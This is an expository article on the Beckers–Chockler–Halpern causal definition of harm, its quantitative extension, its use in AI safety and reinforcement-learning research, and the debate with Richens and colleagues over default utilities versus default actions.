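# Sander Beckers's formal definition of harm in AI safety: how it has been used and criticised

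## What the definition says and what it was meant to do

The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern (BCH) definition of harm is a formal test for whether an event harmed someone. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who study the logic of causation, published it in 2022. Roughly, an event harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than both a default level of well-being and the outcome an alternative would have brought. The three researchers wrote with autonomous systems in mind, and AI safety researchers have since drawn on their work.

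Regulation motivated the definition. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) pointed out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, including in the passage on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission had also reported that stakeholders wanted the word defined. In the UK, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission advised in 2022 that manufacturers, rather than drivers, should be responsible for the crashes of self-driving cars. Beckers and his coauthors argued that autonomous systems need a formal definition because they lack the informal understanding of harm that people rely on.

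Philosophers had little to offer Beckers and colleagues. Ben Bradley had concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with more coherent ones. The account he thought most widely discussed is the counterfactual comparative account. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes this as the view that an event harms someone if that person "would have been better off" without it. Bradley thought the account had two very serious problems. The first is preemption, where an event brings about a bad outcome that something else would have brought about anyway, so the victim would have been no better off without the event. The second is distinguishing between harming people and merely failing to benefit them. Some philosophers prefer a causal account, on which an event harms by causing a bad state. Beckers and colleagues complained that none of these philosophers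 had defined "cause" formally, so they took a formal definition from computer science.

### Causal models and actual causes

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. Background variables get their values from outside the model, and an assignment of values to them is called a context. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so the context determines the values of all the other variables. To work out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recomputes whatever depends on it.

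The simplest notion of cause this allows is the but-for cause, an event without which the outcome would not have happened. Bradley's example of preemption shows where it fails. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him had he still been alive. Without the heart attack, Batman would still have died, so it is not a but-for cause of his death, and the counterfactual comparative account implies that it did him no harm, which hardly anyone believes.

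Beckers and colleagues model the story with five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. H is the heart attack and C the cannonball striking the body. S is death by heart attack, K is death by cannonball, and D is death from either. The equations are:

- S = H
- K = C and not S (the cannonball kills only a man whose heart is still beating)
- D = S or K

In the actual course of events H and C are both 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. If H is set to 0, S becomes 0, which lets K become 1, and D stays at 1. This is why the but-for test fails. But if K is also held at 0, its actual value, since the cannonball did not kill anyone, then D becomes 0. Batman lives, so the heart attack counts as a cause of his death.

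Holding some facts as they were while changing the event is the central device of the test that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, had put forward. Beckers and colleagues restate it as a contrast, because harm is a comparison. The event X = x, rather than X = x′, is an actual cause of the outcome O = o, rather than O = o′, under three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and O = o both happened.
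- **AC2.** There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that holding them at their actual values and changing X to x′ gives O = o′, an outcome incompatible with o.
- **AC3.** The cause contains no superfluous part.

When no variables are held fixed, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. Variables may be held fixed only at their actual values, and Halpern proved that the resulting test is stricter than two earlier versions. He knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and thought the best one could do was to show that a definition is useful. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern note that most of their analysis of harm would hold unchanged with other definitions of actual cause that use causal models.

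Preemption also matters for machines, as a case in the 2022 paper shows. A military drone is deciding whether to bomb a camp. A refugee camp lies close to a camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, and the drone bombs the refugee camp instead of the rebel camp. Because the refugees would have died either way, a but-for test would clear the drone of killing them, which would be an undesirable result in a safety standard.

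### The three conditions

To define harm in terms of causation, Beckers and colleagues add three things to a causal model: a variable O for the outcome, a utility u between 0 and 1 for each value of O, and a default utility d, also between 0 and 1. The utility is normally that of the person affected, but one might well use the parent's utility to judge whether a parent harms a child by refusing it ice cream. The default can vary with the context, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it.

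Suppose X = x happened and the outcome was o. The event harms the person if some alternative x′ satisfies the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms the person if the same alternative satisfies the third as well:

- **H1.** u(o) < d. The outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2.** X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than some O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′). The event caused this outcome in place of a better one.
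- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from x′ with nothing held fixed. The alternative would not really have turned out worse.

H2 formalises a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Bontly, who in 2016 defined harm through contrasts between events and between states of affairs. The definition adds H1 to separate harming from failing to benefit. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, he has caused Robin to be worse off than Robin might have been, so H2 holds. But Robin wasn't entitled to the clubs, and if the default is his utility without them, H1 fails and there is no harm. In the heart attack case, the natural default is being alive, and all three conditions hold. H3 holds because the cannonball would also have left Batman dead.

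The definition includes H2 because H1 and a plain test of causation would together count causing someone to fall below the default as harm, even when the default is out of reach. For example, where surgery can only buy a patient time, a successful operation leads to an outcome below the default of a healthy life. Yet the alternative was death, so it would be odd to call the operation harmful.

The philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg give a harder case. Barney takes Pill A on Monday and skips Pill B on Tuesday, wrongly believing that A alone will cure him. He ends up partly cured. Taking both pills would have cured him fully, and without A nothing would have helped. Taking A caused an outcome below the default of full health. But not taking it would only have led to something worse, so H2 fails and taking Pill A does not count as harming him. Under the same conditions,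 skipping Pill B does count as harming him, as one would expect, since taking it would have completed the cure.

Under the definition, an act counts as harm if the person affected would have fared better under at least one suitable alternative. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than if both eyes had been sprayed, but the Joker still harms him because he could have left Batman alone.

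Beckers and his coauthors kept H3 separate because intuitions differ on whether an event harms someone when the alternative would have been even worse. Harm and strict harm rarely differ, because they do so only when the actual outcome lies between a better one, reachable only by holding some fact fixed, and a worse one that would really have followed. Strict harm is also close to the counterfactual comparative account. When the outcome is below the default, the two can disagree about a given alternative only if its real result would have been exactly as good for the person as what happened. This is true of the Batman case, and of a parent forced to choose which of two children will live. Choosing the other child would have been just as bad, but if the chosen child's survival is held fixed and the choice is switched, both children live. The choice therefore strictly harms the parent under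 the BCH definition but not under the comparative account.

In the longer journal version of their paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) insist that they use "harm" in a morally neutral sense, since forest fires cause harm just as people do. The definition is not meant to assign blame.

### How much harm, and the self-driving car

A yes-or-no verdict is of limited use to a system that must pick the least harmful of several actions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, therefore gave the definition a quantitative form. For each alternative x′ and outcome o′ that pass the causal test in H2, the harm is

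max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

The harm of the event is the largest of these values, or zero if no alternative passes. The inner minimum caps the comparison at the default, so if an alternative would have made someone rich, only the part of the shortfall below the default counts.

The main example illustrates both forms. An autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead, eight seconds away. Its driver, Bob, is supposed to get ten seconds' warning before he has to take control, so an alert would come too late. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt, though less badly than if he had hit the stationary car. Suppose the manufacturer gave the car only two options in such cases, to do nothing (F = 0) or to steer into the fence (F = 1). Let C = 1 mean that the stationary car is there, FH = 1 that Bob's car hits the fence, and CH = 1 that it hits the stationary car. The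 equations are F = C, FH = F, and CH = C and not FH. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car, and the default utility is 1.

| | F | FH | CH | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The car does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The car does nothing, with CH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row makes this a case of harm. Bob's car did not hit the stationary car, so AC2 permits holding that fact fixed while removing the swerve, and Bob is then unhurt. H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1, and H2 holds because swerving rather than doing nothing caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1. The amount of harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. H3 fails because Bob's utility in the middle row, where nothing is held fixed, is 0, which is less than 0.5. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer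 can then admit the harm and argue that it was justified. Representing Bob's own complaint, that the car should have alerted him, requires a model with a third option.

Some readers will object to the last row, which describes a car that neither swerves nor hits the obstacle in its path. Carlson and his two co-authors judged that a case of essentially this form involves no harm. Beckers and his colleagues disagree, and reply that without a stated definition of causation, it is impossible to reconstruct how Carlson's group reached its verdict.

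The formula also assigns the same harm to doing nothing as to hitting the fence, although Bob would much prefer the fence. If the car had done nothing, CH would actually have been 1, so it could not be held at 0, and the best outcome the test could reach by switching to the fence is 0.5. The harm of doing nothing is therefore 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. H3 distinguishes the two options, because doing nothing would have strictly harmed Bob. A designer who used the number without this distinction would lose the reason for swerving.

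So far the context is known and only one person is affected. To handle uncertainty, *Quantifying Harm* assigns each context a probability. The obvious method is to multiply the harm in each context by its probability, add the results to get each person's expected harm, and sum over everyone. The paper argues that this can give inappropriate answers. Under plain addition, a one-in-a-thousand risk of a 0.5 harm to each of a thousand people counts the same as a certain harm of 0.5 to one person, and it doesn't matter whether those at risk are scattered across a country or all live in one village. Drawing on decision theory, the paper considers both weighting the probabilities before taking the expectation and adding a penalty for policies that burden one group.

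### Publication

One of the three authors attended a talk by Jonathan Richens, which prompted them to look closely at harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson had proposed a rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* in April 2022, using a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and his co-authors posted the quantitative paper, *Quantifying Harm*, on 29 September 2022 and the qualitative one on 11 October. The qualitative paper appeared that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and an expanded version with the same three conditions appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2024. *Quantifying Harm* appeared at IJCAI, a general AI conference, in August 2023.

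## Who has used the definition in AI safety, reinforcement learning and liability research

Most researchers who cite the BCH definition do not use it in their own work. The exceptions are Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who adopted it as a candidate for specifying what an AI system must not do, and Bellot, Richens and Everitt, who reworked it into a different formula. Both groups included someone from the original debate. Halpern, who co-wrote the definition, was in the first group, and Richens, who had proposed the rival definition, was in the second.

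### A candidate safety specification

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance about a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a serious failure and the system may meet conditions in use that it never met in testing. They propose an architecture with three parts that would provide a quantitative guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces either a proof that the system meets it or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

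Dalrymple and colleagues cite Beckers and his coauthors when discussing general-purpose assistants, whose specifications may need a broad definition of harm. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the quality of this specification is limited by the world model it relies on. Engineers can often specify a narrow system without a general notion of harm. For automated medical research, a limit on how dangerous a proposed molecule may be could be enough.

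An appendix, "A Definition of Harm", restates the BCH definition with H1 and H2 but without H3. It also gives a definition of causation, described there as simpler than the real one: A rather than A′ causes B rather than B′ if B′ would have happened had A′ happened. This is the but-for test, with no other facts held fixed.

The simplification changes what counts as harm. Batman's heart attack no longer harms him, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Doing nothing harms Bob, but steering into the fence no longer does, because doing nothing would have been worse for him. A designer choosing between those two actions might well prefer this answer, but Beckers and his coauthors had argued against it. H3 also becomes redundant, because when nothing is held fixed, the better outcome in H2 is the one that would really have followed, so every harm is a strict harm. The simplified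 definition is roughly the counterfactual comparative account with a default utility added, and it has the same problem with preemption.

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "an appealing starting point" that one could put into a safety specification and verify against a world model. They add that implementing it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". Their main argument doesn't depend on it, since their architecture would accept any formal statement of harm. Halpern, who helped develop the definition, is one of the paper's seventeen authors, so the appendix is weak evidence that the definition has persuaded anyone new.

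### A guardrail that leaves harm open

Yoshua Bengio, another of the seventeen, went on to work on the verifier. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) mention the frameworks of Beckers and Richens for quantifying harm and say that their own approach "remains agnostic". They represent harm by a variable H, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and leave others to decide what counts as harm.

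Their problem is how to limit the risk of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member sees. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm would be safe, but would let the least plausible member veto everything. So they weight each theory τ by its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data so far, and pick the theory that maximises

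P(τ | data) × P(H = 1 | proposed action, τ, data).

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound for observations that are independent draws from one fixed source. If the true theory started with a probability above zero, then after enough data the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this cautious theory gives. For data that are not independent, they prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest one given by a set of credible theories.

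They tested these guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The most conservative versions kept explosions rare by rejecting almost every action, which also kept rewards low. They defined harm as a reward above the threshold, so the experiment did not need a theory of causes or defaults.

The yes-or-no form of the BCH definition could in principle supply H if each theory were a causal model. Bengio and colleagues allow the probability of harm to be any function of the theory, the data, the situation and the action. But one of their illustrations is a fixed rule about which resulting states are harmful, and no such rule can reproduce the BCH verdicts. A rule that marked all states below the default as harmful would block surgery that can only delay a patient's death, even though the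 BCH definition allows it. They list how to specify harm as an open problem, and point to work on AI systems that learn to interpret safety rules written in ordinary language.

### The causal harm gap

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about an AI system's view of the world from its decisions. They assume that the system behaves as if guided by its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer watches it. Many models can fit the same behaviour, but the observer may still want to know whether the system's decisions are harmful according to its own model.

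The main text answers this for the counterfactual comparative account, and cites Beckers and colleagues among the sources for that account. An appendix cites the same paper as the example of a different, causal account, on which a decision harms someone only if it causes harm. There is some basis for both labels, because the BCH definition requires causation as well as a better alternative. For the causal account, Bellot and colleagues define a "causal harm gap". With y₁ as the harmful outcome and y₀ as the harmless one, it is

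Ω(d₁, d₀, c) = P(d₁ would have led to y₁ | the system chose d₀, y₀ followed, situation c).

In some cases in situation c, the system made the baseline decision d₀ and no harm followed. The gap is the proportion of these cases in which decision d₁ would have led to harm, according to the system's model. Judea Pearl, who developed causal models of this kind, had already studied this quantity as the "probability of sufficiency".

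Nobody can observe what would have happened under d₁ in a case where the system chose d₀, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal the gap. The theorem that accompanies the definition gives upper and lower limits for it. Both start from the rate of harm when the system always chooses d₁. For the upper limit, one subtracts the proportion of all ordinary cases in which the system chose d₁ and harm followed; for the lower limit, one subtracts the overall rate of harm in ordinary behaviour. One then divides each result by the proportion of ordinary cases in which the system chose d₀ and no harm followed.

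For example, suppose a system chooses each decision half the time, and harm follows 30% of d₁ decisions and 10% of d₀ decisions. Harm then occurs in 20% of all cases, and 45% of all cases are d₀ decisions without harm. The upper limit is (0.30 − 0.15)/0.45, or about 33%, and the lower limit is (0.30 − 0.20)/0.45, or about 22%. The observer learns that, by the system's own model, d₁ would have led to harm in about 22% to 33% of the cases that were harmless under d₀.

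Behaviour reveals less about one kind of fairness that Bellot and colleagues also consider, which depends on how much a system expects its utility would change if a person had belonged to a different group. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the possible values of this change always span a range of width 1 that includes zero, so an observer could never conclude from behaviour that the system meant to be unfair.

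The formula keeps little of the BCH definition. It has only two outcomes, one of them labelled harmful in advance, so it needs no separate default utility and harm has no degrees. It also drops the search for facts to hold fixed, and therefore the definition's treatment of preemption. If the cannonball is certain to come, Batman dies even without the heart attack, so there are no harmless baseline cases to count and the gap is undefined. The formula also measures how likely a decision that has not been taken was to harm someone, whereas the definition determines whether an actual event did. The paper uses the definition to represent a second family of views about harm, for which behaviour is also informative.

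### Comparing outcomes directly

Some researchers measure harm against a natural baseline, without using a theory of actual causes. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) cite both BCH papers as earlier work on harm in machine learning, but adopt the counterfactual comparative account because they consider it the most widely accepted. They study systems that give a human expert a shortlist of answers they must choose from. Such a system can raise average accuracy, but by their definition it causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong using it.

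Straitouri and colleagues use a measure close to the one Richens, Beard and Thompson propose in *Counterfactual harm*, but reverse the counterfactual. Applied here, the earlier measure would start from an expert using the system and compare the result with how that expert would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues start from the expert working alone and ask what the system would have changed, so they can estimate the harm before anyone deploys it. They assume that shortening a list never turns a right answer into a wrong one as long as the correct answer stays on it. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the expert is right alone and the shortlist omits the correct answer. No experiment can verify the assumption, so they also give looser bounds that rest on a weaker, testable one.

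They applied the method to a dataset in which 145 people had sorted noisy images into 16 categories, but left out the noisiest images because people did poorly on them. Every setting that could shorten the list caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm. A default utility would have added nothing, since an answer is either right or wrong and the expert working alone is an obvious comparison.

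In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy for choosing actions from the rewards they bring. Here too, the policy that does best on average may be bad for particular people. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) illustrate this in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* with four imaginary patients who need treatment twice. Always choosing surgery gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the treatments leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication for the second treatment lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

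Their harm rate is the probability that an action a turns out worse than a reference action a′ for patients in a given state x:

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x),

where Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have under a. They subtract this rate, multiplied by a penalty β, from each observed outcome, and then train a policy on the adjusted data with a standard algorithm. Estimating the rate is difficult because no patient's outcome under both actions is ever observed. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how strongly the two outcomes are correlated, and repeat the analysis under different assumptions.

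They tested the method on simulated data and on monthly records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over five years. For the HIV data, with an assumed correlation of zero, their estimates were:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without regard to harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned with penalty β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Learned with penalty β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| Treatment pattern in the data | 3.345 | 0.383 |

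Across all the penalties and correlations Li and colleagues tried, the harm rate was 51% to 76% lower than under the policy that ignored harm. The outcome was also 6% to 19% lower, which is a real loss, although they describe the overall outcome as comparable. All of these policies still did much better than the treatment pattern in the data.

The paper builds on statistical work about the proportion of people a treatment leaves worse off, not on the BCH definition. It cites neither the BCH papers nor *Counterfactual harm*. Its account of harm also differs from the BCH definition in simple cases. For example, it counts a patient who does well on either drug but slightly better on the reference drug as harmed by the other drug. Under the BCH definition, that patient is not harmed if their outcome is at or above the default.

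*Do no harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) applies a similar comparison to the control of machines. Designers commonly penalise a learning system for breaking a safety constraint, but it is unclear how large the penalty should be when the system starts in a state where a violation may be inevitable. Vaskov and colleagues limit the counterfactual harm of the system's policy, measured against a default safe policy.

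### From harm to responsibility

The 2022 paper had a legal and regulatory purpose, but a finding of harm does not settle who is responsible for it. Beckers (2023) addresses that question in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. On this account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. For current AI systems, Beckers takes control to mean that the program was running correctly. The belief condition explains why a train driver is not responsible for the death of someone who illegally drove across the tracks, even though the train caused it.

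To escape responsibility under that condition, an agent should first minimise the probability of the outcome and then, where possible, the probability of causing it. The outcome need not be bad. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on how good or bad the outcome was, whether the action prevented something worse, and what the agent would have had to give up to act differently. The self-driving car, for example, could have avoided putting Bob into the fence by doing nothing, so it would probably count as responsible for that outcome. It is less clear whether the car deserves blame, because it spared Bob a worse crash.

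Beckers suggests that one natural use of a formal definition of responsibility is to require an AI system to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. He says that the BCH analysis of harm "could easily be integrated" with that definition, but he leaves that step for later and deals only with responsibility in the paper.

Combining the accounts would require one notion of cause, and at present they use two. The BCH papers use Halpern's test. Beckers criticises that test in the 2023 paper and instead develops an older idea, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed. Each shot is sufficient by itself, so on the older idea each is a cause. Under Halpern's test, only the two shots together count as the cause, because the victim still dies if only one shot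 is changed. The BCH definition can accommodate other accounts of causation, as its authors point out, but the choice of account would affect whether either assassin, taken alone, harmed the victim.

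## The dispute over default utility and over which causes count as harms

Richens, Beard and Thompson give the fullest criticism of the BCH definition in an appendix of counterexamples, which they added to a later version of *Counterfactual harm*. Beckers and colleagues answered several of these counterexamples in the journal version of their paper. Both groups define harm using a causal model and a comparison with some default. They disagree about whether the default should be a level of well-being or an action, and about whether facts may be held fixed when making the comparison.

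### A default action instead of a default utility

Richens and his coauthors start from the counterfactual comparative account, but let whoever applies the definition name a default action ā to compare with. Suppose an agent took action a in situation x and outcome y followed. The counterfactual harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(ā would have led to y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

where U is the utility of the person affected and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. It is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, averaged over what might have happened, with the cases in which they would have been worse off counted as zero. The basic formula holds no facts fixed, so it is a but-for comparison. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference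 in expected utility between a and ā.

A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, Richens and colleagues have the system maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the system's aversion to harm. The system then accepts extra harm only if the extra benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large.

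They illustrate the difference with an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. If the penalty is large, it cancels the investment, because it penalises the trade for market swings that the assistant did not cause. If the default is to leave the investment alone, an assistant that penalises harm makes the trade once λ exceeds about 12. The paper also applies the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default. Compared with the most effective dose, a somewhat lower one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

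### What the choice of default decides

Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs he had thought of giving him, because Robin's default is to have no clubs. Beckers and colleagues then change the background so that Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. The default is then plausibly that Robin gets clubs, so Batman harms him by keeping them. Their other example is a customer who considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default is to tip, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

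The causal structure is the same in all these cases, and the utilities can be too, so only the default can account for the different verdicts. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge this but give no general recipe for choosing a default, because many factors can affect the choice and reasonable people disagree about it. They call this flexibility a feature, and it does help to describe disputes. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family may compare the result with what a human doctor would have achieved, and the hospital with what its policy could have achieved. Under the definition, they disagree about the default.

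That is less useful to a court or regulator that has to decide who is right. The default enters the definition only through H1, so it can prevent an event from counting as harm, but it can't make an event harmful if no alternative passes the causal test with a better outcome. When such an alternative exists, as it does in most serious disputes, the default determines whether the event counts as harm, so a manufacturer that could choose a low enough default would never count as harming anyone.

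The default can also change what a system should do. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a doctor can either prescribe a drug that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) or perform an operation that kills the patient with probability p (utility 0) and otherwise cures them fully (utility 1). With a default of 1, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of p, so the operation is less harmful if p is below 0.5. *Quantifying Harm* suggests a default of 0.5 if the patient has grown used to life on the drug. The drug then does no harm, and the operation does an expected harm of 0.5p. The paper presents this as a reasonable refusal to gamble with a good enough result, but it makes the drug less harmful for any p above zero, even one in a million.

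Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether context determines which acts count as harms. Alastair Norcross, in *Harm, context, blame, and significance* (2025), defends the view that it does. Eggleston objects that someone could then say that they truthfully called an act a harming yesterday although it was not one. *Some acts really harm* defends the standard view that some acts are harms without qualification. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, would remove the freedom to choose a baseline by always comparing how a person ends up with how they would have fared had the agent left them alone. This gives the expected answer about the golf clubs, but if withholding a tip counts as leaving the American waiter alone, then on this account it does not harm him.

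The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* replaces the single default with an interval, [d_h, d_b]. Utility below d_h can be a harm, utility above d_b can be a benefit, and anything between is neither. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present costing $15 to $20, a guest who brings nothing harms the child and one who spends $50 benefits the child. The formula for harm is unchanged except that d_h replaces d. The interval allows for ordinary outcomes that nobody would call harm or benefit, but someone still has to choose d_h.

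The paper also calls for empirical and philosophical studies of what determines the default. It cites experiments by Rigoli and colleagues, in which people chose differently in low-value and high-value contexts although the possible payoffs and their probabilities were identical. Either a shifting default or a shifting utility function would explain this. Even a clear result would show only where people put the default, and they may put it in the wrong place. *Expectations bias judgments of harm against others* reports four studies in which participants compared events whose victims suffered similar harm but had faced different risks beforehand. Participants judged the events to be worse when the victims had been at lower risk, which the paper regards as a bias with pernicious moral consequences. If defaults followed expectations, people who live with danger would have low defaults, and the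 same injury would count as less harm to them.

### Default actions and standard care

Beckers and colleagues argue that default actions have a worse problem. In their example, a doctor prescribes a standard, reliable medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, they say. But the obvious default action is to prescribe the standard medicine, which is what the doctor did, so comparing the doctor's action with the default shows no harm. A default utility avoids this result because it need not be the utility of any particular action.

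In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the morally preferable action. Comparing the medicine with no treatment shows that it hurt the patient, while judging whether a doctor was negligent requires comparing what the doctor did with standard care. Medical researchers likewise have to name the control before they can state a treatment's effect.

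Beckers and colleagues respond that nothing then determines which actions may serve as the default, so the original question of whether the doctor caused harm has no answer. This complaint is fair, but it applies almost equally to their own default utility. The main advantage of a default utility is that the same number can be used for everything that might have harmed a person. A default action has to be chosen separately for each agent, which is hard to do for something like a forest fire.

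The rival definition, from Richens and his coauthors, also lets the user ignore some of the causal paths by which an action affects the outcome, because but-for comparisons fail in cases of preemption. They defend this with two stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing the $2 he has. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot reach them, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Both stories have the same equations, but intuitively only the theft harms Bob. Ignoring Alice's effect on Eve gives a harm of 1, as intuition requires for the theft, and including it gives zero, as intuition requires for the shooting. The BCH definition classes both as harm but not strict harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who may pick the paths can tailor the result. That happens in these stories, because the equations don't determine which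 paths to ignore and the choice is based on the intuition it was meant to explain.

Defaults that change over time raise another difficulty. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine three options for latent tuberculosis:

- **No treatment:** a sixth of patients die within a year, and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- **Strong antibiotics:** half are cured with some side effects, and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
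- **Weak antibiotics:** a sixth are cured without side effects, and the rest develop tuberculosis that resists only the weak drugs.

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated. A health service that always took current practice as its default could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, each time for good reason, and end up with a treatment that harms most patients when measured against the original default of no treatment.

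This is a problem for a measure that only counts how many people are better or worse off, which is how Sawant and Stensrud define counterfactual harm. The formula in the original paper also weighs how much each person gains or loses. A system that maximises U − λh leaves the default only for an action with higher expected utility, so it never returns to an option it has left. In Sawant and Stensrud's example, all three options have the same expected utility, and a system with any aversion to harm would stay with whichever it started from.

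### Harms that nobody could have prevented

Richens and colleagues mainly object that the causal test classifies too many things as harms. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. The first will fire if the soldier's officer swims out to save him, and the second will fire if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

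The officer could not have saved the soldier. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and Halpern's test lets us hold that fact fixed while supposing that the officer enters the water. The second sharpshooter then does not fire either, and the soldier lives. Staying on the bank is therefore an actual cause of the death, and the officer harmed the soldier under the BCH definition. The counterfactual harm is zero, because a rescue attempt would have ended just as badly. Yet the BCH definition counts this even as strict harm, since H3 excludes only alternatives that would have been worse.

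Swimming out can also count as harm, but only in a model with separate variables for drowning and death by gunfire, like the one that separates Batman's heart attack from the cannonball. If the officer had swum out, one could hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire and that the soldier did not drown, and the soldier would then have survived had the officer stayed on the bank. Both options get the same amount of harm, so the measure would not favour the wrong one. The problem is that an investigator would later find harm whatever the officer had done.

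Beckers and colleagues discuss a simpler case. An officer is about to order two soldiers either to shoot someone or not to. One soldier is an enemy spy who will do the opposite of what the officer says, so one of them will shoot the victim whatever the order is. If the officer orders them to shoot, it seems right to say that he caused the death. If he orders them not to, it seems much less right, even though the two orders play the same part in the causal structure. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem about causation in general and set it aside.

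They are right about the source of the problem, but a definition of harm that relies on a causal test inherits the test's mistakes. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, had already developed one alternative test that does not define causes by holding facts fixed. It combines the older idea of a necessary element in a sufficient set with a condition about what would have happened otherwise. But no test based only on the equations can distinguish the two orders in the spy case, because the equations treat them alike. Beckers and colleagues note that a common remedy is to add norms, such as the difference between ordering a shooting and not ordering one. This would fit poorly with their view that harm is morally neutral, since moral norms could then enter the definition of harm through the definition of a cause.

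They use that view to answer another of the rivals' examples. Batman again keeps his golf clubs, but this time Eve plans to rob Robin and would not dare to if Robin were holding a club. Batman does not know this, and Eve robs Robin. Since Eve clearly harms Robin, the default utility must be higher than Robin's utility after the robbery. Giving Robin the clubs would have prevented the robbery, so by this reasoning Batman harms him as well. Richens and colleagues consider this a mistake because Batman had no obligation to give away his clubs and merely failed to benefit Robin. If keeping the clubs is the default action, Batman does no harm.

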